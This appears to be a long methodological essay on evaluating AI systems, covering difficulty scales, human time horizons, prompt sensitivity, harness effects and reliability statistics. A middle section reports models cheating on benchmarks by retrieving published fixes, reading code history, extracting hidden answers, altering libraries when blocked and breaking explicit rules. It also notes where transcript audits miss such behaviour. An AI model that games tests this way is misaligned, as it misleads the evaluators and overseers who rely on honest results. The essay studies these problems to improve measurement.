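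Later tests support both sides in part. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. On River Crossing, models solved instances with more than 100 pairs once the researchers excluded unsolvable ones. With a boat that holds four, repeating the same procedure can take any number of pairs across, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the size of the boat is also considered.

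In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further with the Tower of Hanoi. Their harness gave a small model the strategy and the current position, prompted it repeatedly for the next move, and chose each move by a vote among the answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without error. Single moves were evidently well within the model's competence. But the harness supplied the strategy and kept track of the position, so the result is not evidence that the model could plan the solution alone.

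To separate the effect of answer length from that of puzzle size, an evaluator could ask for ten moves from the middle of a small puzzle and ten from the middle of a large one. The answers would be equally long, so any difference in success would have to come from something else about the larger puzzle.

### Rating each demand separately

Structural parameters such as the number of digits, disks or steps have no common unit, so they cannot show whether a logic puzzle is harder than a chemistry question. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) uses written rubrics to rate very different items on the same scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint with the same title as their 2026 paper.

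The method has 18 scales. Eleven measure cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five measure demands for knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure features that can make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and its rubric describes every level and gives three examples of each. A story that tests whether the reader can follow a character's false belief might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

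The researchers made the scales comparable by tying each level to how rare success is among people. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer an item at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. The scales therefore depend on a judgement about what people can answer rather than on which AI systems exist.

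Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every item on every scale, which produced 289,944 ratings. They ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand, a plot they call a characteristic curve. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to 50%.

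A simple plot of this kind would be confounded, because an item that needs only level 2 logic may also need level 5 chemistry. Testing every combination of levels would take at least 6¹⁹ items, or about 600 trillion. The researchers instead kept an item at level l of a scale only if none of its other demands was higher than l. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 items. Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B passed 62% of them, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3.

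Adding hard items would lower the model's average score but barely change its estimated ability. Adding other models would not change that estimate, because the curve uses only this model's results.

The selection rule removes items on which another demand is higher but keeps those on which another is equally high. In this collection, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others. A model that fails at high levels of one of these demands may be failing because of another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on such correlations. Better estimates would need items that are high on one demand and low on the rest.

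To fit the curves, the researchers also add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it half of the total weight. This hardly matters if a model's success rate already falls below 50% within the tested range. But some of the reported abilities are above 5, and those depend heavily on the imaginary point because the battery has no separate levels beyond 5. For the same reason, I would not read an ability of 6 as twice an ability of 3, although the researchers designed the scales to allow such ratios.

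A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile. All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their profiles are now mainly of historical interest. Larger models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while reasoning models did better on logic, quantitative problems and identifying relevant information. Reasoning models also seemed better at modelling minds, but only about 300 items tested this.

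The ratings describe benchmarks as well as models. A Chinese civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also had considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score on it could have many causes. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of demands to show where a model's ability ends.

### Harder without demanding more ability

Zhou and colleagues call atypicality, volume and unguessability extraneous dimensions. Each changes the chance of success for reasons that a test of reasoning or knowledge is not meant to measure.

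Atypicality is how uncommon an item is and how unlikely it is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests. It is meant to detect success through memorisation. But a rater can only guess an item's atypicality from its text, and a strange-looking question may still have been in a model's training data.

Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the item. Ten simple additions require the same skill as one, but if a model gets each right 95% of the time and must get all ten right to pass, its success rate is about 60%. An evaluator who ignores volume will underestimate the model's skill at arithmetic. Tests that use the Tower of Hanoi have the same problem on a larger scale.

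Unguessability is the percentage chance of getting an item wrong by guessing or by following obvious cues. It is 75% for a question with four equally tempting options and 90% for one with ten. Questions in the MMLU benchmark have four options and those in MMLU-Pro have up to ten, so some of a model's drop in score on MMLU-Pro may come from fewer lucky guesses.

Zhou and colleagues found that these three dimensions alone could predict success fairly well. Part of that predictive power may come from other demands, because atypicality and volume correlate strongly with several of them. Questions that need advanced reasoning, for example, also tend to be unusual and slow to answer. The finding therefore does not mean that most successes came from memorisation, short answers and luck.

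### Predicting success on new items

A useful measure of difficulty should predict results on items a system has not yet attempted. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its only inputs were the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared this approach with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a language model they had fine-tuned on the full question text.

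Their main figure was the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models:

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
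| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text, with a fine-tuned model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings had no advantage over the full text. They helped most on entirely new benchmarks, where the summary of words was no better than chance. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed success rates. On new benchmarks, the average gap was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

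Even so, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 wrongly orders one in four pairs of a success and a failure. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the predictor's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers blame training items that missed some combinations of demands and included too few hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The shortage of hard items will be worse for the much stronger models of 2026.

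Good prediction also does not prove that each scale measures the demand it is named after. The most useful single input was the rating for calibrating knowns and unknowns, which is about recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Many items may depend on recognising those limits, or GPT-4o may have given high ratings on this scale to questions that looked hard in general. The predictor would work in either case, but the ratings would explain the failures only in the first.

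### A language model as the rater

ADeLe relies on GPT-4o for its nearly 290,000 ratings because people could not realistically have made that many. The researchers gave GPT-4o the rubric and the item, told it to reason step by step, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 5.

They compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people on 900 of the ratings, 50 for each scale. Three of the five rated each item independently. If their ratings differed by two or more levels, the group discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise a majority vote decided. They measured agreement with r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ratings, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It averaged 0.83 among the people and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o.

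These figures make the agreement look closer than it is. On the usual formula for r_WG with six levels, two raters who differ by one level on every item still score 0.83. A one-level error may matter little in an average over thousands of items, but it matters a good deal when someone uses one item's profile to explain one failure. The five raters were also among the paper's authors, so their agreement does not show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

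GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, which reintroduces some circularity. If it gave high ratings to the items it found hard, those ratings would predict its own failures unusually well. It was the most predictable of the 15 models, but this was also true under the two methods that do not use its ratings, so circularity is probably not the main reason.

Random mistakes in the ratings make predictions worse, so a more careful rater might improve on the published accuracy. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. A rater that cannot solve the hardest items may misjudge what they require, and this becomes more likely as the systems under test become more capable than the rater. The researchers suggest a second rubric that would divide items at level 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, but a rater would still have to be able to tell those levels apart.

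### How long the task takes people

ADeLe treats the time that an item takes as extraneous. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it as the measure of difficulty. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that took anywhere from seconds to many hours. They then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted this curve for each system:

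P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system has a 50% chance of success. A system with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The formula resembles the two-parameter model, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. But because METR gets t from people, it estimates only h and β from the system's results, and testing other systems does not change either estimate.

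However, the time depends on who does the task. METR mostly hires people with relevant skills who have not seen the task before. In one comparison, Kwa and colleagues gave such contractors issues from METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The issues were the same for both groups, but the maintainers had more context because they already knew how the code was organized and why it worked as it did.

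If the same ratio held for every task, a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would become 7 to 24 minutes based on maintainers' times. The system would be no less capable, so a horizon means little unless we know whose times it is based on. For an AI system that starts work on an unfamiliar codebase, the contractor is probably the fairer comparison. A company that wants to know whether the system could replace its own maintainers should use the shorter horizon.

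Because the range is so wide, the two groups may also rank tasks in different orders. Suppose one issue takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor five times as long, while another takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a contractor 18 times as long. The first is harder for maintainers, but the second is harder for contractors (180 minutes against 100). No single correction factor could convert maintainer times into contractor times.

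METR also calculates a task's time from successful attempts. If many people give up on a task and only the quickest finish it, the recorded time will understate how hard it was. A task can also take a long time because it has many easy parts, as with the ten additions. Time can still predict failure on such tasks, since each part is another chance to make a mistake, but we can't tell from it whether a system failed because one part was too hard or because there were so many parts.

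In 2026, a researcher tried to find out which aspects of task difficulty human completion time doesn't measure. For each of METR's longer tasks, the researcher calculated the difference between the average success rate of four recent models and the rate that their horizon curves predicted. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether a system could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it needed a new idea.

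Almost none of the features explained the differences. The three that the researcher had picked in advance as most promising all had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only one feature reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task. When they were, models did somewhat better than their curves predicted.

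This is only weak evidence that such features do not matter. The tasks were all software tasks that a computer could grade, the yes-or-no ratings were crude, and errors in the human times would also have shown up as unexplained differences. METR also scores a run as zero when the model cheats, which may have hidden some of the pattern. The researcher still believed that models are much better at some kinds of task than at others of the same length, and suspected that the main reasons were familiarity from training and the chance to improve a solution in small steps.

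## What the context supplies: wording, examples, hints and available answers

METR's contractors and maintainers fixed the same code issues, but the maintainers were much faster because they already knew the code. Context can give an AI system a similar advantage. Some of it lets the system show what it can do, and some of it completes part of the task for the system.

| What the context does | Usual effect | Example |
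|---|---|---|
| States the task unclearly | Hides competence | The tests check a requirement that the instructions leave out |
| Demonstrates the method | Reveals competence if the system lacked only the answer format; inflates it if the test is about the method | A solved problem comes before a similar one |
| Gives away part of the answer | Inflates competence | A bug report names the function to change |
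| Makes the whole answer retrievable | Inflates competence | The published fix is online |
| Distracts | Hides competence | A long, irrelevant document comes with the question |
| Signals that this is a test | Either | The system looks for a known answer, or deliberately does worse |

A single benchmark can contain some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. SWE-Bench Pro gives a system a description of a problem in a real codebase and scores its changes with hidden tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks. They repaired or discarded 141 mainly because the tests required something the instructions never stated, and 22 because the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. In one task, two systems followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".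 The instructions for another task specified which block of code to change. Unstated requirements make capable systems fail and leaked details help weaker ones pass, so an average score can look about right even if many individual results are wrong.

To check a rewritten instruction, the researchers asked a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, to solve the task from the new text. They kept the rewrite only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

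### Rephrasing the question

Even clear wording can shift a score. Jo and Wilson measured this by rewording questions for the seven small models from their comparison of theories. The tasks included picking a rhyming word, judging whether an argument is valid and spotting sarcasm. Each task had about 150 alternative formats from earlier research. For every question, Jo and Wilson drew 20 of these formats at random and compared the model's success rate on them with its success rate over 20 attempts at the original wording. They also shuffled any answer options.

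The two success rates differed by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than its average over the rephrasings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On a task about causation, a smaller model scored above a larger one in both the Qwen and Gemma families with the original wording, but averaging over the rephrasings reversed both orders. Giving every system the same wording is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair, because the same wording can help one system and hurt another.

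What these results imply about capability depends on what the analyst assumes about the phrasings. If θᵢ is a system's capability on question i, its average success over m phrasings approaches this value as m grows:

(1/m) · Σⱼ φᵢⱼ → θᵢ + δᵢ

Here φᵢⱼ is the result on phrasing j, and δᵢ is the average shift caused by the kind of phrasing the evaluator used. An analyst who treats the benchmark's own wording as typical assumes δᵢ is zero for that wording, while one who prefers the rephrasings assumes it is zero for them. In this experiment, their estimates for the same model could be 15 points apart.

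Jo and Wilson got similar model rankings from average accuracy and IRT, but IRT separated some models that average accuracy could not, and it needed fewer questions.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may come from other causes. Jo and Wilson report that results on a typical question varied by 10 to 50 points between phrasings. However, they appear to have drawn only one answer per phrasing, so each result was either 0% or 100%. A model that was right half the time whatever the wording would show a variation of 50 points by chance alone. A rephrasing can also change the question. In one printed sample, the options for a rhyme with "declare" change from "beer" and "wear" to "bear" and "wear", both of which rhyme. This may be a misprint, but a model marked wrong on such an item would still have chosen a word that rhymes.

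The shifts were smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two stronger models from 2025, at roughly 0 to 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the rephrasings for this test, which may have given it an advantage.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports much larger effects from question format, step-by-step prompting and the permitted length of answers. Together, these could move the same model's score from near zero to about 90%. Few evaluators would choose the worst combination, so this range is better read as a maximum than as a typical error.

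### Examples and hints

A worked example before the question can teach a system the required answer format or the method that the test is meant to measure. To find out which, an evaluator can also try an example that has the right format but solves an unrelated problem. If both examples raise the success rate by the same amount, the system probably lacked only the format.

An example can also contain an answer. τ-bench tests how well systems handle customer-service conversations, and its example file reportedly overlaps with its test set. A system that receives those examples may be copying a solved test task rather than learning from a demonstration. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that the choice among τ-bench's four original harnesses changes the same model's score by up to 0.267. An evaluator would have to rule out overlapping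 examples before crediting such a gain to a better harness. Measuring how many successes depended on the overlap would require rerunning the affected tasks with fresh examples.

### Answers within reach

Coding benchmarks often use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the answers already exist. In some tasks of the original SWE-bench, the bug description contained the solution. In others, the copy of the code given to the system still held its later history, including the fix. SWE-Bench Pro had the same fault. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one of its models jumped by 20% on this benchmark over a weekend, to about 64%, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. The model had been finding reference solutions in the leftover history.

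*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 found existing fixes while working on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain did the study at Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts without knowing which attempts had passed. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the code's history in 9%.

Cybersecurity tests have the same problem because people publish walkthroughs of old competition challenges. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark built from such competitions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, had earlier searched its own records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which defines cheating as exploiting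 a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

| Test | Share affected | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of successes | The model retrieved the known fix |
| Cybench, 22 models, no rule against looking | 37% of successes | Any sign that the model looked for the answer |
| Cybench, CAISI's records | At least 0.3% of attempts | The model passed because it found an answer or walkthrough online |
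| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's records | At least 0.1% of attempts | The model passed because it found a newer version of the code |

The two Cybench figures differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they measure different things. Kouremetis and colleagues included any pass in which the model searched for the challenge by name, whether or not the search helped. CAISI counted only successes it could attribute to cheating, as a share of all attempts, and called its figure a lower bound. The models also differed. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked, most of them older.

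Evaluators sometimes give systems access to the answers. *SlackBench* (2026), a test of work on shared projects, gave systems an access token that also opened the private repository containing the reference answers, and a few systems retrieved them.

The context can also reveal that an answer exists. In one of Jain's examples, a system tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the bug did not appear because the installed version of the program already included the fix. The system concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

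Systems seem to look for answers mainly when they are stuck. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard tasks in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly every model still searched for answers at some point, rarely on the easier problems and most often on the hardest. Some of the actions he counts as searching, such as listing the installed software, could also be ordinary preparation, so the exact rates are uncertain.

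If this pattern is general, the effect of available answers depends on an item's difficulty. Suppose they raise a system's success rate from 95% to 96% on easy items and from 30% to 70% on hard ones. Success then falls by only 26 points from easy to hard items instead of 65, and the hard items look much easier than they are.

### Whether the system would have succeeded anyway

A system that copied an answer may still have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's ordinary harness. If every success that involved retrieval had depended on it, the model would have scored about 32% without retrieval. When Jain removed the code's history and restricted web access, it scored 73.0%. On these figures, it lost about a quarter of the successes that had involved retrieval.

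Dan and colleagues found something similar with another frontier model. It had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend counting only passes without any sign of cheating. This measure gave an average of 26.1%, compared with 41.5% for all passes, and they attribute the whole gap to cheating. Only 2 of GPT-5.4's 10 passes were clean, so by this measure its score was inflated fivefold. But when they added an instruction not to look up solutions, GPT-5.4 passed 11 challenges, 9 of them cleanly, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. Both increases in clean passes are larger than the roughly four challenges by which they expect two runs of the same model to differ. The clean passes without the instruction therefore understated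 what these models could do, although the full count did overstate what they had done unaided.

### What counts as success

Even if evaluators detect every shortcut, they still have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

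| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is more than 20 times the lowest, 11.3 hours, although both are based on the same model and the same attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

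Scoring cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules. This is useful to someone who needs those rules kept, but it probably underestimates the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Scoring cheating as success measures how often the model can pass the test by any means.

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well. METR also lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five working years.

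METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmark results that the model was not far beyond its competitors. It also noted that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Changing the instructions may therefore change both how the model behaves and how much of its behaviour counts as success.

A scorer can also give wrong answers high scores when nobody is breaking a rule. Zhang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which systems collect trade records. Its scorer checked the form of a submission and the system's own summary of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. Coding tests can have narrower versions of this fault. After Dan and colleagues had repaired SWE-Bench Pro, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*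 (2026) found wrong solutions that would pass on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One listed the right output for each of the 16 queries in the tests. These findings don't show how often systems submit such solutions.

### Checking what the context did

The most direct control is to remove the suspect information and rerun the test. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the system was relying on something the evaluator removed, which may include legitimate help. Jain's stricter harness allowed connections only to approved sources of software packages. This also cut the model off from online documentation, which may explain part of the 14-point drop.

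If removing information does not lower the score, either the system did not need it or another copy remained. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the code's history and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that these fixes may be incomplete. Dan and colleagues went further, allowing a connection only to the model itself. Some systems that could no longer fetch a fix altered the software libraries around their code instead. The researchers therefore now apply each system's submitted changes to a fresh copy of the task before scoring them.

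Telling a model not to look at available answers is less effective than removing them. Kouremetis and colleagues found that 11 of 185 passes still involved cheating under the strictest wording they tried, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

Removing a document also shortens the input, which may make it easier to handle. The evaluator can separate the two effects by replacing the document with irrelevant text of equal length. Suppose a system passes 60% of items with no document, 75% with the suspect document and 50% with an unrelated one of the same length. The document's content raised the pass rate by 25 percentage points, the difference between the last two figures. Comparing only the first two would give 15, because the extra text itself lowered the pass rate by 10. The replacement should resemble the original, for example a report about a different bug,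 because random characters would be easy to ignore. This control rules out length and format as explanations for a gain, but it does not show whether the useful content was a fair clarification or the answer itself.

An evaluator can test whether the context gives away the answer by withholding the question and supplying everything else. With four answer options, guessing gives 25%, so a system that picks the right option 45% of the time without seeing the question must be using other information. The options may differ in length or style, an accompanying document may point to one of them, or the item may have appeared in the model's training data. A high score without the question shows that a system can pass without understanding it. A low score is less informative, because the context may still contain answers that are usable only with the question, such as a file that lists answers by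 question.

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts the evaluator had not thought to remove. Kouremetis and colleagues first had a language model judge each transcript, but it overlooked evidence in those with more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious phrases and commands, had the judge reconsider transcripts where the two disagreed, and left the unresolved cases to a person. Such a review can rule out visible copying, but it cannot detect an answer the model memorized during training. It also does not show what would have happened without the shortcut, which is why Jain needed both the audit and the rerun.

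### When looking things up is part of the job

Finding and using information is also a competence, and people in most jobs need it. *CTFusion* (2026), another study of cybersecurity challenges, points out that human competitors normally begin by searching the web for related techniques and cases. Jain accepts that access to a codebase's history may be part of the task if the test measures how well systems use it. In the first condition of the Cybench experiment, nobody had told the models not to look for solutions, so "cheating" is arguably a harsh word for what some of them did.

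A closed test can understate what a system will do with normal tools, as the objection says. But open access does not make a benchmark of old problems a good guide to real work, because every item has a published answer. A company that finds a new bug in its own software cannot look up the fix, so a system that succeeds by retrieving answers will do much worse there, even if it is allowed to search and searches well. Researching a technique does help with new problems, and Kouremetis and colleagues did not count it as cheating.

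An evaluator can let a system search without giving it access to the answers by using problems with no published solutions. Jain prefers tests built from private code for this reason, and *CTFusion* uses live competitions. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem loses this advantage, so the evaluator has to keep finding new problems and showing that the new set is as hard as the old one.

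## How much of a score belongs to the harness

The harness around a model determines much about how it works on a task, including whether it can search the web. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores from the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

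The games were the same, and the main difference was in what the model could remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier thinking. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through before it acts:

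| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max and high. At any one setting, switching the harness changes the score by 36 to 81 points. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

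OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation in July, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and it gives no separate score for each setting. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra, on games it keeps private, also support this explanation.

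Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter adds the other 37.2. The split could be different if the harness were changed first, because Sol might gain more or less than 37.2 points from the Provider Adapter.

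Other teams have since reported high scores with their own harnesses. The vendor Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. The official score is 30.16%, and the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. People can also build knowledge into a harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games, from April 2026, for a "Human Intelligence Harness" that ARC Prize built itself. At the time, the best models scored below 1% on the private games in the official harness.

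### What a harness controls

A harness builds prompts, runs tools, returns the result of each action to the model, selects what to keep when the history grows too long, and controls when to retry or stop.

These choices can determine whether the same mistake causes a small delay or a failed task. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks of computer work and read the records of many runs. One harness, OpenHands, stops a run when a model repeats an identical failing action. This ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On a task about a payments system, OpenHands stopped Kimi after four such commands, when it had finished its design but had not written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

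Another harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on their final command. GPT-6 Astra did well in PI anyway, because it set its own time limits on most of its commands. A third harness, openJiuwen, asks the model to continue when its answer hits the length limit. It resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

A harness can do the work that a benchmark is meant to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this fault in their trade-records benchmark, which also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. The harness retried failed requests, moved through the pages of data, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

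The researchers then left those decisions to the models and scored the submissions against the correct records. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the scorer would not have separated the models, since seven models tested in the original harness submitted identical records. The weakest models may have scored zero because they failed at the mechanical job of writing out all the records again, rather than because they made the wrong decisions.

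Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude from this that a score can support a claim about a model's skill at certain decisions only if the harness at least leaves those decisions to the model. If it does not, the evaluator can change the harness so that the model makes them, or report the score as a result for the whole system.

### Dividing the variation in scores

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, can be used to estimate how much each source contributes. It divides the single error term of classical test theory among the conditions of the test, such as tasks and examiners, and estimates how much results would change if those conditions changed.

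*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats harnesses as one such condition. Its main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes results for nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation, coding, science and customer service. The data contain 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses. One network at two reasoning settings counts as two models. The researchers also fitted a second, much smaller dataset, the Harbor Index, with nine models and four harnesses.

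For each benchmark, they model the log-odds of success on one attempt as a sum:

log-odds of success = μ + T + M + H + TM + TH + MH

Here μ is the overall average. T, M and H are the separate effects of the task, the model and the harness. TM is a model's particular strength or weakness on one task, TH is the same for a harness, and MH is how well a model and a harness suit each other. With only T and M, this would be the Rasch model, with M as ability and T as easiness. The analysis treats every effect as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the variance V of each curve. A large V_MH means changing the harness helps some models much more than others.

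One remaining source of variation combines chance with effects specific to one combination of task, model and harness. Few combinations in the data have repeat runs, so the analysis cannot separate the two. The statistical model fixes this variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution underlying the Rasch curve.

The reliability of a ranking of models is then:

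R = V_M / (V_M + V_TM/n_T + V_MH/n_H + 3.29/(n_T · n_H))

Every model attempts each of n_T tasks in each of n_H harnesses. R is the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind. It is 1 when the two agree perfectly and near 0 when they are almost unrelated.

The formula omits V_H, the harness's own variance, because a harness that helps every model equally does not change their order. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from HAL's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in either harness. A third model, o4-mini, differed by nearly 48 points between the two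 harnesses. V_MH measures this kind of extra change, which can alter a ranking.

V_H drops out only when all models run in the same harnesses. If Claude had run in the worse harness and GPT-5 in the better one, GPT-5 would have led by 12 points.

### Why more tasks cannot replace more harnesses

More tasks shrink two terms in the formula, V_TM/n_T and 3.29/(n_T · n_H), but leave V_MH/n_H unchanged. Suppose that V_M, V_TM and V_MH are all 1. With 50 tasks and two harnesses:

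R = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.553 = 0.64

Of the 0.553 added to the denominator, 0.5 comes from having only two harnesses. Other designs give these figures:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.81 |

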